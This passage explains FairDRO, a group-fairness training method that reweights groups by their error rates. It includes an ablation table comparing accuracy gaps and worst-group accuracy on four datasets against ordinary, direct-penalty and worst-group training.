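Jung and colleagues' method, FairDRO, combines the two tools by using the weights they derived from their penalty on differences in accuracy between groups. Estimates of those differences from a small batch would be very noisy, especially with many groups. FairDRO therefore keeps the weights fixed while training on batches, then updates them using each group's error rate on the entire training set. The updates become smaller as training proceeds, which keeps the weights from oscillating.

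The researchers compared FairDRO with direct training on the penalised loss in an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. For each version, they considered only models that kept at least 95% of ordinary training's accuracy and chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. The table gives the gap in points and, where available, the lowest accuracy for any group.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Direct penalty | FairDRO | Worst-group training |
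|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 6.8, 76.9% | 4.9 | 2.0, 75.6% | 6.2, 78.6% |
| Reoffending | 14.5, 50.8% | 8.6 | 5.2, 53.9% | 6.7, 57.6% |
| Age from photographs | 19.4, 61.0% | 17.6 | 14.3, 65.8% | 18.2, 61.0% |
| Toxic comments | 12.2, 61.3% | 9.8 | 7.1, 62.9% | 12.6, 69.7% |

Adaptive weights left a smaller gap than the direct penalty on all four data sets, with overall accuracy at most 1.2 points lower. The comparison can't show that batch noise caused the difference, because the direct penalty also used differences in log loss instead of error rates. FairDRO would have the same problem as MinDiff in a network that made no training errors, since all groups would then have the same error rate.

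Worst-group training did better than FairDRO for the worst-off group on three of the four data sets. On the census data, FairDRO closed most of the gap but left the lowest group accuracy below that of ordinary training. FairDRO's negative weights explain part of this. When Jung and colleagues disallowed negative weights, the gap on the census data rose from 2.0 to 5.8 points, but the lowest group accuracy also rose, from 75.6% to 77.4%.
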